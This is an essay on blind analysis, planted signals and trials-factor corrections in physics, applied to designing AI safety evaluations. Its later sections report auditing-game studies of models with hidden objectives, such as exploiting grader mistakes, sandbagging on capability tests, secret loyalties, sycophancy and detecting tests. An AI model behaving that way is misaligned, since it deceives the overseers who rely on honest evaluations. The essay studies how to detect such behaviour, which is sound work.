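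Trask and colleagues report that the arrangement worked from end to end, but they publish no safety scores, so the pilot is evidence about confidentiality alone. They put the extra computing at under 5%, a figure from a 2023 article by the chipmaker Nvidia. Legal agreements and code review were a greater burden. The pilot used a small model on a machine with a single graphics processor, and a much larger model would need many such machines working together.

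AVERI could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list, because Gemini depends on Google's proprietary software and the engineers thought replacing it with open-source parts would take too much work. AVERI knew about this limit and accepted it. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, and a Google service signed and verified the report that contained the hash. An enclave protects its users from the cloud provider as long as the provider does not collude with the chip's manufacturer, but here the provider also owned the model and was running code that the evaluator had not seen. The pilot probably protected well against questions leaking into training data by accident, and less well against a developer determined to get them.

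AVERI's staff were testing a single model, so they knew whose responses they were grading, and they saw the outcome as they graded. The test was therefore not "double-blind" in the sense used for drug trials. MLCommons working groups had written the criteria for a violation, which left AVERI less room to adjust them. But the encryption would not have stopped the graders from dropping prompts they decided were unfair after reading the responses.

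The evaluators also had no easy way to tell whether Google's customers were using the version they had tested. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer could show evaluators one version and sell another. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier, which would expose a swap without revealing anything about how the model works.

### Hiding the model's name from the grader

A grader who knows that an answer came from a colleague's model may score a borderline answer more generously. Laboratory scientists face a similar risk when they measure samples. *Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results* describes a test of this risk in research on ALS, a disease of the motor neurons. An experimenter who did not know that the exercise was about blinding measured a type of nerve connection in tissue from healthy animals and from animals with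 a mutation that causes ALS. Without knowing which group each sample came from, the experimenter found no significant difference in size. The experimenter then measured the same slices again, mixed in with others, this time knowing the groups. The connections in the ALS animals now measured about 20% smaller ($p = 0.0017$).

The comparison involved only one person, and the unblinded round included extra slices, which may explain some of the difference in results. Finding a significant result in one round but not the other also doesn't prove that the rounds differed. But among five earlier studies of the same question, the two that reported blinding generally found much smaller changes.

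Some AI tests already hide the models' names. In HUMAINE, for example, the research company Prolific has a representative sample of people compare models blind, according to VentureBeat. To measure how much a name matters, evaluators could show each grader the same answer with either the right name, a rival's name or no name, chosen at random. Any systematic difference in the marks would then come from the name. The experiment would be especially easy with a language model as the grader, since it can mark the same answer under each name without access to its earlier marks.

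Removing the name from an answer does not always hide which system wrote it. The replies from the two agent products that Gringras compared differed so much in length that a grader would soon have learned to tell them apart. Evaluators can put short answers into a common format, but not a long argument or a refusal whose wording is part of what they are grading. A language model used as a grader may also prefer prose that resembles its own, regardless of the name attached.

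Even if the graders never guess who wrote an answer, the person who adds up their marks can still decide, after seeing the total, that certain questions were faulty.

### Blind analysis outside physics

In 2015 the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter argued in *Nature* that other sciences should adopt blind analysis. They proposed that one person or a computer program alter the values or labels in the data while the rest of the team wrote and debugged the analysis. Before unblinding, the team would agree to publish the result whatever it was.

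Good drug trials already follow a similar order. According to *Addressing researcher fraud*, the trial's staff submit a detailed analysis plan to the US Food and Drug Administration, a second programmer checks the analysis programs, and the staff correct the data and lock the database. They unblind the study and run the programs only after these steps. The practice is rare in other fields. *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of 515 studies linking brain measurements to psychological traits, found 26 that mentioned preregistration and none that reported a blind analysis.

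Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers (2023) compared the two methods in *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project*. They gave 120 teams of analysts data from the same survey of 10,535 people in 24 countries, and asked them whether religious people report higher well-being and whether this depends on how normal it is to be religious in their country. Of these teams, 61 preregistered their analysis, which means they submitted a plan before they saw the data. The other 59 developed their plan on an altered version of the data and submitted it before they received the real data.

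*A Many-Analysts Approach to the Relation Between Religiosity and Well-being*, the researchers' own summary on Bayesian Spectacles, estimates that a team had a 38% chance of departing from its plan with preregistration and a 20% chance with blinding. Ten of the eleven teams that changed their rules for excluding participants had preregistered, as had eight of the nine that changed how they measured religiosity or the other explanatory variables. The published paper gives a Bayes factor of 71.40, meaning the data were about 71 times as probable if blinding reduces departures as they were if it does not. (The summary gives 11.40, which is weaker but still strong evidence.) The researchers had expected blinding to save time, but both methods took about as long.

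The difference probably arose because the blinded teams could see the quirks of the data and plan for them. AI evaluators would benefit from this too, because a model's replies are often unexpected. For example, few evaluators would think to write a rule in advance for a program that mistakes the pronoun "I" for an answer.

The experiment is weaker evidence that blinding prevents bias. The researchers counted the departures from the plan that teams reported, but a team can follow its plan and still get the wrong answer. No comparison group worked with the real data from the start, so nobody can say how much bias either method removed. There may have been little bias to remove on the main question. All 99 teams whose results the researchers could put on a common scale found that religious people report higher well-being, although only eight had figures that matched another team's.

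Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025), in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, suggest using blinding to settle disputes. They had taken part in a large project to repeat published studies. The original authors could comment on each protocol in advance, but many raised problems only after seeing the new results. Some of these problems were real, including coding errors on both sides. But because debugging is often one-sided, as Barlow describes, no one could tell whether the original authors would have complained if their finding had held up.

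Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen propose sending the original authors the finished analysis code and a version of the data with the outcomes shuffled among participants. The authors could still see how many people dropped out or failed a comprehension check, but not whether the effect was there, and they would have to raise any objections before they knew the result. The two researchers demonstrate the shuffling on three of their own replications, but they have not tested whether it prevents disputes.

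AI developers are in a similar position to those original authors. A developer whose model has failed a safety test has a strong incentive to find fault with the questions, and its objections would be more credible if it had made them before learning the score. But it would need to see at least some of the questions first, which the 2026 pilot was designed to prevent. An evaluator could compromise by showing the developer a sample of questions and then retiring them.

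### A blinded comparison of two models

Suppose a developer tests its new model and its old one on the same 1,000 prompts to see whether the new one gives more unsafe answers. The new model gives 70 unsafe answers and times out on 60 prompts. The old model gives 80 unsafe answers and times out on 20 prompts.

The analysts must decide how to treat the timeouts. They could count them as safe, since the model produced nothing harmful. They could leave them out, since the model produced nothing to judge. Or they could count them as unsafe, on the grounds that a model must show it is safe. The last column of the table shows what the analysts would see in a blind analysis.

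| Rule for timeouts | New model unsafe | Old model unsafe | True difference (points) | Displayed difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 7.0% | 8.0% | −1.0 | 7.3 |
| Leave out | 7.4% | 8.2% | −0.7 | 7.0 |
| Count as unsafe | 13.0% | 10.0% | +3.0 | 3.3 |

Under the strict rule, the new model looks worse by about 2.1 standard errors, which many researchers would report as a real decline in safety. Under either of the other rules, it looks slightly better, by an amount well within the noise. Analysts who could see the true differences would know which rule gave the result they wanted.

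To prevent this, the team needs what *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* calls a data guardian, someone independent who controls access to the data. The guardian runs the analysts' code and, as KTeV's fitting program did, shows them only

$$D_{\text{hidden}} = \pm(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}) + C$$

where $p$ is a model's rate of unsafe answers. The random sign has the same effect as swapping the two models' labels. The guardian draws $C$ at random, say between −10 and 10 points. In the table, the sign is negative and $C$ is 6.3.

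When the analysts switch from the lenient rule to the strict one, the displayed difference falls from 7.3 to 3.3. They learn that the choice moves the result by 4 points, but not whether the new model is ahead under either rule. They have to choose between the rules by arguing about what a timeout means.

The guardian must withhold each model's own score and the file that links replies to models, because either would let an analyst work out the true difference. Analysts who know that the new model is slow can also guess which one it is if they see that one model has three times as many timeouts as the other. The guardian should therefore report only the total, 80 timeouts in 2,000 replies. If the analysts guess the sign anyway, $C$ still hides which model is ahead.

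The analysts then write down their rules for timeouts, unreadable replies and faulty prompts, along with the grader's instructions. They give a frozen copy of the rules and code to the guardian, who then reveals the sign and the constant. If they chose the strict rule, they have to report that the new model gave more unsafe answers.

The guardian could also use the psychologists' method and toss a coin for each prompt to decide which model's mark goes in column X and which in column Y. This removes any systematic difference between the columns, so the analysts can freely explore the whole table of marks. But they can no longer see how much each choice would change the real result.

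An enclave could act as the guardian. If both parties approved an automatic grader and a set of scoring rules, and the enclave released only the final score, they would have fixed the analysis before anyone saw the outcome, but they would have no chance to notice if the grader was broken.

These measures protect only decisions made after the models have answered. The prompts, scaffold and time limit affect the answers, and choosing them may matter most on tests of dangerous capability. Evaluators can't make these choices blind, because they need to see whether one attempt at elicitation worked before trying another. But they can do that work on separate practice tasks and freeze the set-up before the real test.

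### When the transcripts give the answer away

Someone who reads a transcript, the full record of what a model wrote and did during a task, can often tell which model produced it and whether it passed. By contrast, a physicist can study one decay in an experiment like KTeV without learning whether the final value will be high or low.

How much this reveals depends on the size of the test. Suppose an analyst reads 100 transcripts from each model in the example and recognises the author every time. With about 8% of answers unsafe, the difference between the two samples has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, so the analyst can't detect a true difference of 1 point. A difference of 20 points would be obvious, but few scoring rules could reverse it. Small tests of long tasks are more vulnerable, because evaluators who read every transcript in a set of only 40 will know the score before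 the analysis begins.

Evaluators can't stop reading transcripts, because they find many scoring bugs that way. A constant of at most 10 points cannot hide a bug as large as Gringras's 48-point gap, but it could hide one worth 4 points. Blinded analysts would therefore have to read transcripts routinely instead of waiting for a surprising score, which would also make their debugging less one-sided.

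They could do this reading on a part of the test that they later discard. In the example, they might read both models' replies to 100 of the 1,000 prompts, fix whatever is wrong and leave those prompts out of the final result. As with the physicists' tuning samples, discarding a tenth of the data reduces precision only slightly. If a bug affects 3% of one model's replies, there is a 95% chance that at least one case will appear among 100 replies. A bug that affects 0.3% will probably be missed, but it can change that model's score by at most 0.3 points. The readers still have to recognise a bug when they see one, and a test with 40 long tasks has too few to discard any.

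A team could also let some members read everything but give them no say in scoring. These readers would tell the analysts, for example, that the program mistakes a pronoun for an answer, without saying which model this affects or how often. The analysts would then decide how to fix it. However, a reader who favours one model could report only the bugs that lower its score. The team can reduce this risk by giving readers a random sample with equal numbers from each model and a fixed list of things to check. Very small teams may not have enough people to separate the two roles.

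Some bugs will surface only after unblinding. In *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, a psychology study with a blind analysis, the researchers discovered after unblinding that a typo in the code had mislabelled some of the stimuli. Because there was only one way to correct it, they made the fix, reported the change and still treated the analysis as planned. AI evaluators could do the same. Where a bug has several reasonable fixes, they should publish the score under each.

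Developers may not have time for blinding during training, when they want scores quickly to see whether a change has helped. The disguise itself takes almost no computing time, but the analysts have to finish arguing about the rules before they see the result. That is probably not worth the trouble for a score that only the developer's own engineers will use. When a score will be used to decide whether a model is safe to release, a delay of a few days seems acceptable. But if a model does something dangerous during the test, someone must be free to act at once. In many drug trials, an independent committee can look at the unblinded data and stop the trial. In an AI evaluation, the people who read the transcripts but have no say in the scoring could do the same.

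## Planting known signals to test the search

A team that hides its results and freezes its analysis can still learn very little from finding nothing, because its search might have missed a real signal. If the search catches a fraction $d$ of real signals, it finds nothing with probability $1-d$ when one is present. Finding nothing is good evidence that no signal is present when $d = 0.95$, but when $d = 0.1$ the search will probably find nothing whether or not a signal is present.

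In a search for dark matter, the unseen material that makes up about a quarter of the universe, an unusually quiet run can make a weak experiment seem to rule out signals it could hardly have seen. Physicists allow for this in their published limits. Baxter, Bloch and colleagues (2021), in *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches*, advise teams not to claim any limit below the smallest signal they had a reasonable chance of detecting.

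Physicists plant known signals to find out what a search would detect. These signals test the instruments and the software and, when planted secretly, also test whether people notice a signal, believe it and resist explaining it away.

### Fake gravitational waves

LIGO looks for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space from colliding black holes and neutron stars. Each detector has two arms 4 kilometres long with mirrors at the ends, and a passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other. Riles (2013), in *Gravitational Waves*, gives $10^{-21}$ as a typical fractional change for a detectable event. Over 4 kilometres, that is a change in length several hundred times smaller than the width of a proton.

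LIGO's staff can fake a gravitational wave by pushing a mirror. Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016), in *Validating gravitational-wave detections*, explain that the early detectors did this with magnets attached to the mirrors, while the current ones use the pressure of a laser beam. The control system responds much as it would to a real wave, so the fake tests every later stage of the search. Physicists can also add large numbers of simulated signals to the recorded data to measure how often the software finds them. The mirror-pushing tests check that these simulated signals are realistic. In a blind injection, only a small team knows that someone has pushed the mirror.

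The most famous blind injection came in September 2010. It looked like two massive objects merging in the direction of the constellation Canis Major, so physicists named it the "Big Dog". They estimated that noise would produce such a strong coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They spent six months checking the signal and wrote a complete paper announcing the discovery. At a meeting in March 2011, the organisers revealed that it was a fake. The exercise showed that the collaboration could take a strong signal from detection to a finished paper, but one loud event is weak evidence of how it would have treated a faint one.

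*Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2010) describes an earlier exercise with two blind injections in data from 2007. One imitated a 12-millisecond burst, which the search for merging objects was not designed to find and did not flag. The other imitated a merger of two objects with 1.1 and 5.1 times the mass of the Sun, which the search was designed to find. But it arrived while earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the detector in Louisiana, and it never reached the main list of candidates because a data-quality veto had removed that period. Vetoes of this type cut the usable data from 115.2 days to 101.1, so a real signal arriving at a random moment would have had a 12% chance of being removed in the same way.

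The physicists had planned to look separately for strong signals in the vetoed periods, which would probably have caught the fake. However, the organisers revealed the injections after the main list was finished and before this second look. When the team examined the signal, it passed every check, and Abadie and colleagues conclude that they would likely have pursued it and ruled out the earthquakes as its cause. They may be right, but they made that judgement after learning that the signal was fake.

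LIGO made no blind injections in the first run of its upgraded detectors, and Biwer and colleagues report no plans for more. They give no reason, but blind injections can cast doubt on real signals. When LIGO detected its first gravitational wave in September 2015, members of the collaboration had to find out whether it was another fake.

### Salt in a dark matter search

CDMSlite, an underground experiment in Minnesota, tried to detect dark matter particles striking a germanium crystal. Vibrations from its cooling equipment kept triggering the detector, and the noise changed over time. The analysts wanted to see every event while they learned to remove the noise, but a hidden box like E791's would have concealed some of them.

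*Search for low-mass dark matter with CDMSlite using a profile likelihood fit* (Agnese, Aralis and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team salted its data with fake events. A program chose a secret number of events, between 280 and 840, at random times during the run and replaced each one's recorded pulse with a fake, leaving the time stamp unchanged. It built the fakes from real detector noise and standard pulse shapes, scaled to match calibration events, and drew their energies from a distribution that was also partly secret. An experienced volunteer compared the salt with the real data, and the team started again whenever the volunteer found a problem. The volunteer then took no further part in the analysis.

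The secret number of fake events was 393. After the cuts, 105 fakes remained in the region where dark matter would appear, compared with 401 real events. An analyst who saw a promising excess there could not tell how much of it was fake. Replacing real events with fakes, rather than adding fakes to the data, kept the event numbering intact. It also discouraged the analysts from fitting their cuts too closely to the events they could see, because they knew an unknown number of real ones would return at the end.

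About 27% of the salt survived the cuts. This figure doesn't measure what share of dark matter events the experiment would detect, because the salt's energies were spread almost evenly, while dark matter would produce mostly low-energy events. The team added the salt mainly to hide the result, and used separate simulations to measure how many good events its cuts would keep.

### The faults LUX found too late

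The LUX collaboration, which searched for dark matter using a tank of liquid xenon deep under South Dakota, salted its data with fake events in a similar way. When a particle hits the xenon, it produces a flash of light and frees electrons, which produce a second flash when they reach the gas above the liquid. Akerib, Alsum and colleagues (2016), in *Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure*, made their fakes by pairing flashes from set-aside calibration data. Someone outside the collaboration withheld the list of fakes until the analysts had settled their selection rules and statistical models.

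After removing the salt, the analysts noticed two groups of faulty events. In one, a single sensor at the edge of the detector had collected about 80% of the first flash, which suggests the light had leaked in from outside the main chamber. In the other, the flash was concentrated in the top sensors and lasted too long, as if the particle had hit the gas. The team added two cuts to remove these events and reported no sign of dark matter.

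Baxter and colleagues consider salting better than a hidden box for spotting rare faults, because analysts can look at all the data. The LUX analysts had this access and still noticed these faults late. One possible reason is that anyone who saw an odd event while the salt was in place could assume it was fake.

For those two cuts, the analysis was no longer blind. Akerib and colleagues argue that the cuts are justified because they set the thresholds using only calibration data, each cut keeps more than 99% of good events, and the rejected events clearly did not come from the liquid. The 99% figure is less reassuring when analysts choose a cut after seeing the events. If they could pick from 100 independent features, each with a cut that keeps 99% of good events, they could find a reason to reject $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, of good events. Removing events also tends to make the published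 limit stricter, and so more impressive.

The physical explanation is a better defence. Light from the liquid should not fall almost entirely on one sensor at the edge, and few other features an analyst might have picked would give such a good reason for a cut. The late cuts probably did no harm, though reporting limits with and without them would have let readers check. If the two groups had contained the only evidence for a discovery, the team would have needed new data to test whether it was real.

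### GAME: hiding real data among fakes

In the 1960s Gerry Lynch, a physicist at Berkeley, did the reverse and hid real data among fakes. His colleagues were hunting for new particles and often mistook chance bumps in their histograms for discoveries. Rosenfeld (1968), in *Are There Any Far-Out Mesons or Baryons?*, describes how Lynch used the program GAME to test his colleagues.

When a colleague brought him a four-sigma bump, Lynch drew a smooth curve through the data, as if the bump were only a fluctuation. GAME then generated 100 random histograms from the curve and printed them with the real one mixed in. Lynch and the colleague asked other physicists to pick the most surprising histogram. The physicists often picked a fake. Rosenfeld prints two of the more striking fakes, with the sort of background curve that an inexperienced physicist might draw. He uses them to show how easily an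 enthusiastic physicist can turn a fluctuation of two or three sigma into one of four or five.

Dorigo (2016), in *Extraordinary Claims*, repeated the exercise with flat distributions and had a program select the most striking histogram in each set of 100. Some of the selected histograms had bumps of 3.5 to 4 sigma, all due to chance.

GAME is also a rough statistical test. If the real histogram is no different from the fakes, a judge has a 1 in 101 chance of picking it, so a correct pick gives a p-value of about 1%. Asking more people about the same printout doesn't make the evidence much stronger, because the real histogram may be the most striking of the 101 by chance, in which case everyone will pick it. A failure to pick it doesn't prove that the bump is a fluke. Symmetry's *new discovery or just another bump* reports that the Berkeley physicists could not tell the real plots from the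 fakes, yet some of the real bumps later turned out to be particles.

AI evaluators could use the same method when a chart seems to show that a new model is worse than the old one on a topic such as medical questions. They could make 100 fake charts by randomly swapping the two models' scores on each question, then ask a colleague to pick out the real chart. This would test how easily they see a pattern in noise, while planted signals test how often they miss a real one.

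### Salted transcripts and auditing games

Salting could also hide an AI evaluation's result from the people who read its transcripts. In the earlier example, two models gave 70 and 80 unsafe replies to 1,000 prompts. The data guardian could secretly replace up to 50 of each model's replies with unsafe ones written in that model's style. A reader who then counts 95 unsafe replies from one model and 90 from the other can't tell which model is worse. The guardian also learns how many of the planted replies the grader catches, and restores the originals before calculating the final score.

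In an auditing game, one team secretly plants a known flaw in a model and other teams try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used a model whose hidden objective was to please the automatic graders used in training by exploiting their mistakes. For example, it added chocolate to recipes that didn't call for it. Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

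The teams examined the same flaw with different levels of access, so the result mainly suggests that access matters. It does not establish a 75% detection rate. The game also included no model without the flaw, so it could not measure how often the teams would have raised a false alarm.

Later in 2025, in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tested AI agents on the same model. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. Another agent, which probed models with many conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 other planted behaviours.

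*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, did include sound models. Some of the five models in the game sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on capability tests. The auditors could not reliably tell these models from the sound ones. Further training on correct answers consistently brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the sound models too. An auditor who took any improvement as proof of sandbagging would therefore raise false alarms.

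In 2026 Sheshadri and colleagues released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties. Their auditing agent did best with tools for questioning the models and benefited less from tools for examining their internals. The advantage of Marks's three successful teams may therefore have come partly from the training data.

People who join an auditing game expect to find something, and they may search harder than in a routine test. LIGO's physicists knew fakes were possible but not whether any given signal was one. A developer could copy this by occasionally slipping a flawed model into its normal safety testing without telling the testers. Someone outside the test would have to know which model it was and make sure nobody released it.

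### What 16 out of 20 would mean

Suppose a safety test finds 16 of 20 planted flaws. Its detection rate is 80%, but with so few trials the exact binomial 95% interval runs from 56% to 94%. (The simple standard error is unreliable for such small numbers.) The test then finds no flaws in a new model.

What this implies depends on how likely a flaw was beforehand. Call that probability $\pi$, and let $f$ be the false-alarm rate, the share of sound models that the test flags. By Bayes' rule,

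$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

The table shows the chance that the model still has a flaw after a clean result, if the test never raises a false alarm.

| Chance of a flaw before the test | If $d$ = 94% | If $d$ = 80% | If $d$ = 56% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 5.7% | 16.7% | 30.6% |

A clean result is reassuring if a flaw was unlikely to begin with. If the chance of a flaw was 50% before the search, it is still 17% after a clean result, or as much as 31% if the true detection rate is at the low end of the interval. That could be too high to release a powerful model.

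False alarms matter more when the test flags a model than when the result is clean. Suppose the test also flags 5 of 20 sound models, so $f$ is 25%, and the chance of a flaw before testing is 10%. These false alarms raise the chance of a flaw after a clean result only from 2.2% to 2.9%. But only about 26% of flagged models would have a flaw, and developers who keep chasing false alarms may start to ignore the flags.

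Planting more flaws would narrow the interval, but slowly. Even a test that found 20 out of 20 could have a true detection rate as low as 83%. It would have to find 72 out of 72 to raise the lower end of the interval to 95%. Repeating the test on the new model may not help much either, because the test could miss the same flaw every time.

The overall detection rate can also hide a type of flaw that the test usually misses. A test that found 16 of the 20 planted flaws might have found only 1 of the 5 that involved sabotaging code, along with all 15 of the others. A clean result would then be weak evidence that there was no sabotage. Evaluators should report the detection rate for each type of flaw, even though the intervals will be wide.

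### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

These calculations assume that a test finds real flaws as often as planted ones. LIGO's physicists could reasonably make a similar assumption about mergers because they could calculate the shape of the waves from Einstein's theory. In dark matter searches, physicists can copy pulses from calibration data, but Baxter and colleagues still name the difficulty of making believable fakes as the main drawback of salting. AI researchers have no theory that predicts what a dangerous flaw will look like.

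Planted flaws could be easier to find than real ones. A developer usually adds them in a short period of extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a habit that emerges gradually over the whole of training. A real flaw might also stay hidden because the model detects that it is being tested. But planted flaws could also be harder to find, since researchers often choose flaws that the model will not disclose, while many real flaws are easy to see.

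In *AuditBench*, the auditing agent's success varied greatly with the method researchers had used to plant the behaviour. It therefore isn't safe to assume that a detection rate measured with one method also applies to flaws that nobody planted. Evaluators could at least plant each flaw in several ways and base their conclusions on the lowest detection rate.

They could also try the test on old models with known, natural flaws. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. A test for sycophancy should distinguish the withdrawn version from the one before it, and the people running the test should not know which is which. This check has its own bias, because it covers only flaws that someone managed to find.

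Another check would borrow from GAME and the CDMSlite volunteer. Evaluators could mix models with planted flaws and models with natural ones, tell experienced auditors what each flaw is, and ask which flaws were planted. If the auditors can tell, the planted flaws are not realistic enough. If they can't, the detection rate is more believable, though the test could still be picking up a difference that people don't notice.

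Until such checks exist, evaluators can calculate how much their conclusion depends on the assumption. If the test in the example finds real flaws only half as often as planted ones, its detection rate falls to 40%. With no false alarms, a clean result would then lower a 10% chance of a flaw to 6%, and a 50% chance to 38%.

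## How physicists correct for searching in many places

Planted signals show how often a search misses something real. A search can also find something that isn't there, and blinding does little to prevent this. Suppose physicists settle every analysis choice before they see the data, then look for an excess in 100 independent places. Even if there is nothing to find, they can expect about one p-value below 1%.

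Physicists calculate two probabilities, both under the null hypothesis. The local p-value is the probability of an excess at least as large as the one observed, at one place chosen in advance. The global p-value is the probability of such an excess anywhere in the range they searched. The trials factor is the global p-value divided by the local p-value.

### Separate tests

The calculation is simplest when the tests have nothing to do with each other. Suppose researchers run $N$ independent tests and the smallest p-value is $p_{\min}$. If there is no effect anywhere, each test has a probability of $1 - p_{\min}$ of giving a larger p-value than that. The probability that at least one test gives a p-value this small is therefore

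$$p_{\text{global}} = 1 - (1 - p_{\min})^N$$

This is the Šidák correction. If the smallest p-value among 20 tests is 0.01, the global p-value is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 0.18. Chance alone would produce a p-value that small in about 18% of such searches.

The Bonferroni correction simply multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests:

$$p_{\text{global}} \le N\, p_{\min}$$

For the same 20 tests, the Bonferroni correction gives 20%. It works because the chance that at least one of several things happens can never exceed the sum of their separate chances. This is true however the tests are related, so researchers can use the correction without knowing the relationship. To keep the overall risk at 5%, they require a p-value below $0.05/20 = 0.0025$ for each test.

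However, Bonferroni can overcorrect badly. If all 20 tests were copies of one another, the researchers would have effectively run one test, and the global p-value would be 1% instead of the 20% that Bonferroni gives.

### Why neighbouring masses are not separate tests

Searches for new particles closely resemble this situation. An unstable particle decays before it reaches the detector, but physicists can work out its mass from the energies and directions of the particles it decays into. They plot how many events they found at each mass, and a new particle appears as a bump on a smooth background. If they don't know its mass, they slide a bump of the expected shape along the plot and check at each position whether including the bump improves the fit to the data.

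Physicists usually measure these masses in GeV, and a proton weighs about 1 GeV. The detector blurs every mass a little, so a bump centred at 100 GeV and one centred at 100.1 GeV consist of almost the same events. A chance excess at one of these masses will therefore appear at the other too.

Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, measured the effect in a simulated search. The plot ran from 0 to 10 in arbitrary units, and the bump had a width (one standard deviation) of 0.2. They generated 300,000 sets of data with no signal and counted how often the largest excess reached a local significance of about 3.2 sigma. The trials factor was 48 when they checked 100 evenly spaced positions and 50 when they checked 350. The extra 250 positions added almost no chances for a fluke, but they would have raised the Bonferroni factor from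 100 to 350. With 350 positions, the true global p-value was about 4%, while Bonferroni would have given 27%. A physicist who relied on Bonferroni could make a real signal look unconvincing by scanning in smaller steps.

Physicists often estimate the trials factor by dividing the range of the search by the width of the bump, which gives 50 here. Grosso and colleagues find that this estimate is about right for an excess of 3 sigma, but that the true factor is about 1.5 times the estimate at 5 sigma. Because the factor depends on the width of the bump, two teams can scan the same data over the same range and correctly get different trials factors if one is looking for a narrow bump and the other for a broad one.

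### Counting upward crossings

The most direct way to find a global p-value is to simulate the experiment many times without a signal and count how often the largest excess is at least as large as the real one. But for an excess of 5 sigma, this takes around ten million simulations. *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010) describes a method that needs only about a hundred.

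At each mass $m$, they compare two fits to the data, one with a bump (or a dip) at $m$ and one with the background alone:

$$q(m) = 2 \ln \frac{L(\text{signal and background})}{L(\text{background})}$$

Here $L$ is the probability of the data under the best fit of each kind. In a large sample, the square root of $q$ is the local significance in sigma, so 5 sigma corresponds to $q = 25$. As $m$ varies over the range, $q(m)$ traces a curve with peaks and valleys.

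If the highest peak is above some level $c$, then the curve either started above $c$ or crossed it on the way up at least once. This gives an upper limit on the probability that the peak exceeds $c$:

$$P(q_{\max} > c) \le P(q_{\text{start}} > c) + \langle N(c) \rangle$$

The last term is the average number of upward crossings in experiments without a signal. The limit is almost exact when the level is high, because hardly any experiment then has two such crossings.

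Crossings of a high level are too rare to count in a hundred simulations. Gross and Vitells count crossings of a very low level instead, $c_0 = 0.5$, which the curve crosses several times in a typical simulation. Then they extrapolate, using a formula that the statistician Robert Davies had derived for how quickly crossings become rarer at higher levels:

$$\langle N(c) \rangle = \langle N(c_0) \rangle\, e^{-(c - c_0)/2}$$

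In their example, 100 simulations averaged 4.34 upward crossings of the low level. At $c = 25$, the formula gives about 2 crossings in 100,000 experiments. Half of these would be dips, so the probability of a chance 5 sigma bump somewhere in the range is about 1 in 100,000.

For strong excesses, the result simplifies to

$$\text{trials factor} \approx 1 + \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; \mathcal{N} Z$$

where $Z$ is the local significance and $\mathcal{N}$ is the effective number of independent regions in the search. In the example $\mathcal{N}$ is 5.58, so an excess of 5 sigma has a trials factor of about 36. Its probability rises from 1 in 3.5 million to about 1 in 97,000, which is a global significance of about 4.3 sigma. An excess of 3 sigma has a trials factor of 22 and falls to 1.9 sigma.

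The factor depends on the size of the excess as well as on the range, because physicists can locate a stronger bump more precisely. The range then contains more positions that they could tell apart, and so more places where a bump of that strength could have appeared.

Gross and Vitells checked their formula against about a million simulations, and it agreed very well for large excesses. The 100 simulations determined $\mathcal{N}$ to within 2.5%, an error too small to matter. The method assumes that the simulated background is right and that the physicists chose the shape of the bump before they looked at the data.

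That second assumption fails when physicists train a neural network to flag anything unusual. The network can adapt to a fluctuation of any shape, and nobody has a formula for how many places it has in effect searched. Grosso and colleagues consider it best to retrain the network on many simulated data sets without a signal and compare the real result with those. At 5 sigma, this would take about ten million rounds of training. Training on one part of the data and testing on the rest takes much less computation, but it leaves less data for the test, which makes a real signal harder to detect.

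Bayesian analysis contains much the same penalty for searching in many places, so the penalty doesn't arise only because p-values take account of bumps that never appeared. A Bayesian calculates how probable the data are if there is a particle of unknown mass by averaging over all the masses it could have. In the simulated search of Grosso and colleagues, a 3.2 sigma bump makes the data about 150 times as probable with a particle of the best-fitting mass as with background alone. Averaging over the whole mass range divides this ratio by about 52, so the data are only about 3 times as probable with a particle as without one.

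### The Higgs boson and the 750 GeV bump

In 2011, physicists on ATLAS and CMS, the two large general-purpose experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, were looking for the Higgs boson, the last unobserved particle in the Standard Model. The theory did not predict its mass, so they had to search across a range of possible masses.

The 2011 ATLAS data contained an excess near 126 GeV. *Combined search for the Standard Model Higgs boson* (2012) reported a local significance of 3.5 sigma and a global significance of 2.2 sigma, which corresponds to a probability of 1.4%. In a fuller analysis of the same data, *Combined search for the Standard Model Higgs boson in pp collisions* (2012), the local significance fell to 2.9 sigma, and the probability of such an excess somewhere between 110 and 600 GeV rose to about 15%.

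By July 2012, new data had raised the excess to a local significance of 5.9 sigma, as the collaboration reported in *Observation of a new particle* (2012). The local p-value was $1.7 \times 10^{-9}$ and the global p-value for the range from 110 to 600 GeV was $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$, so the trials factor was 100 and the global significance was 5.1 sigma. The global significance for 110 to 150 GeV, roughly the masses that earlier results had left open, was 5.3 sigma, so the choice of range made little difference to the conclusion. CMS independently found the same particle with a local significance of 5.0 sigma.

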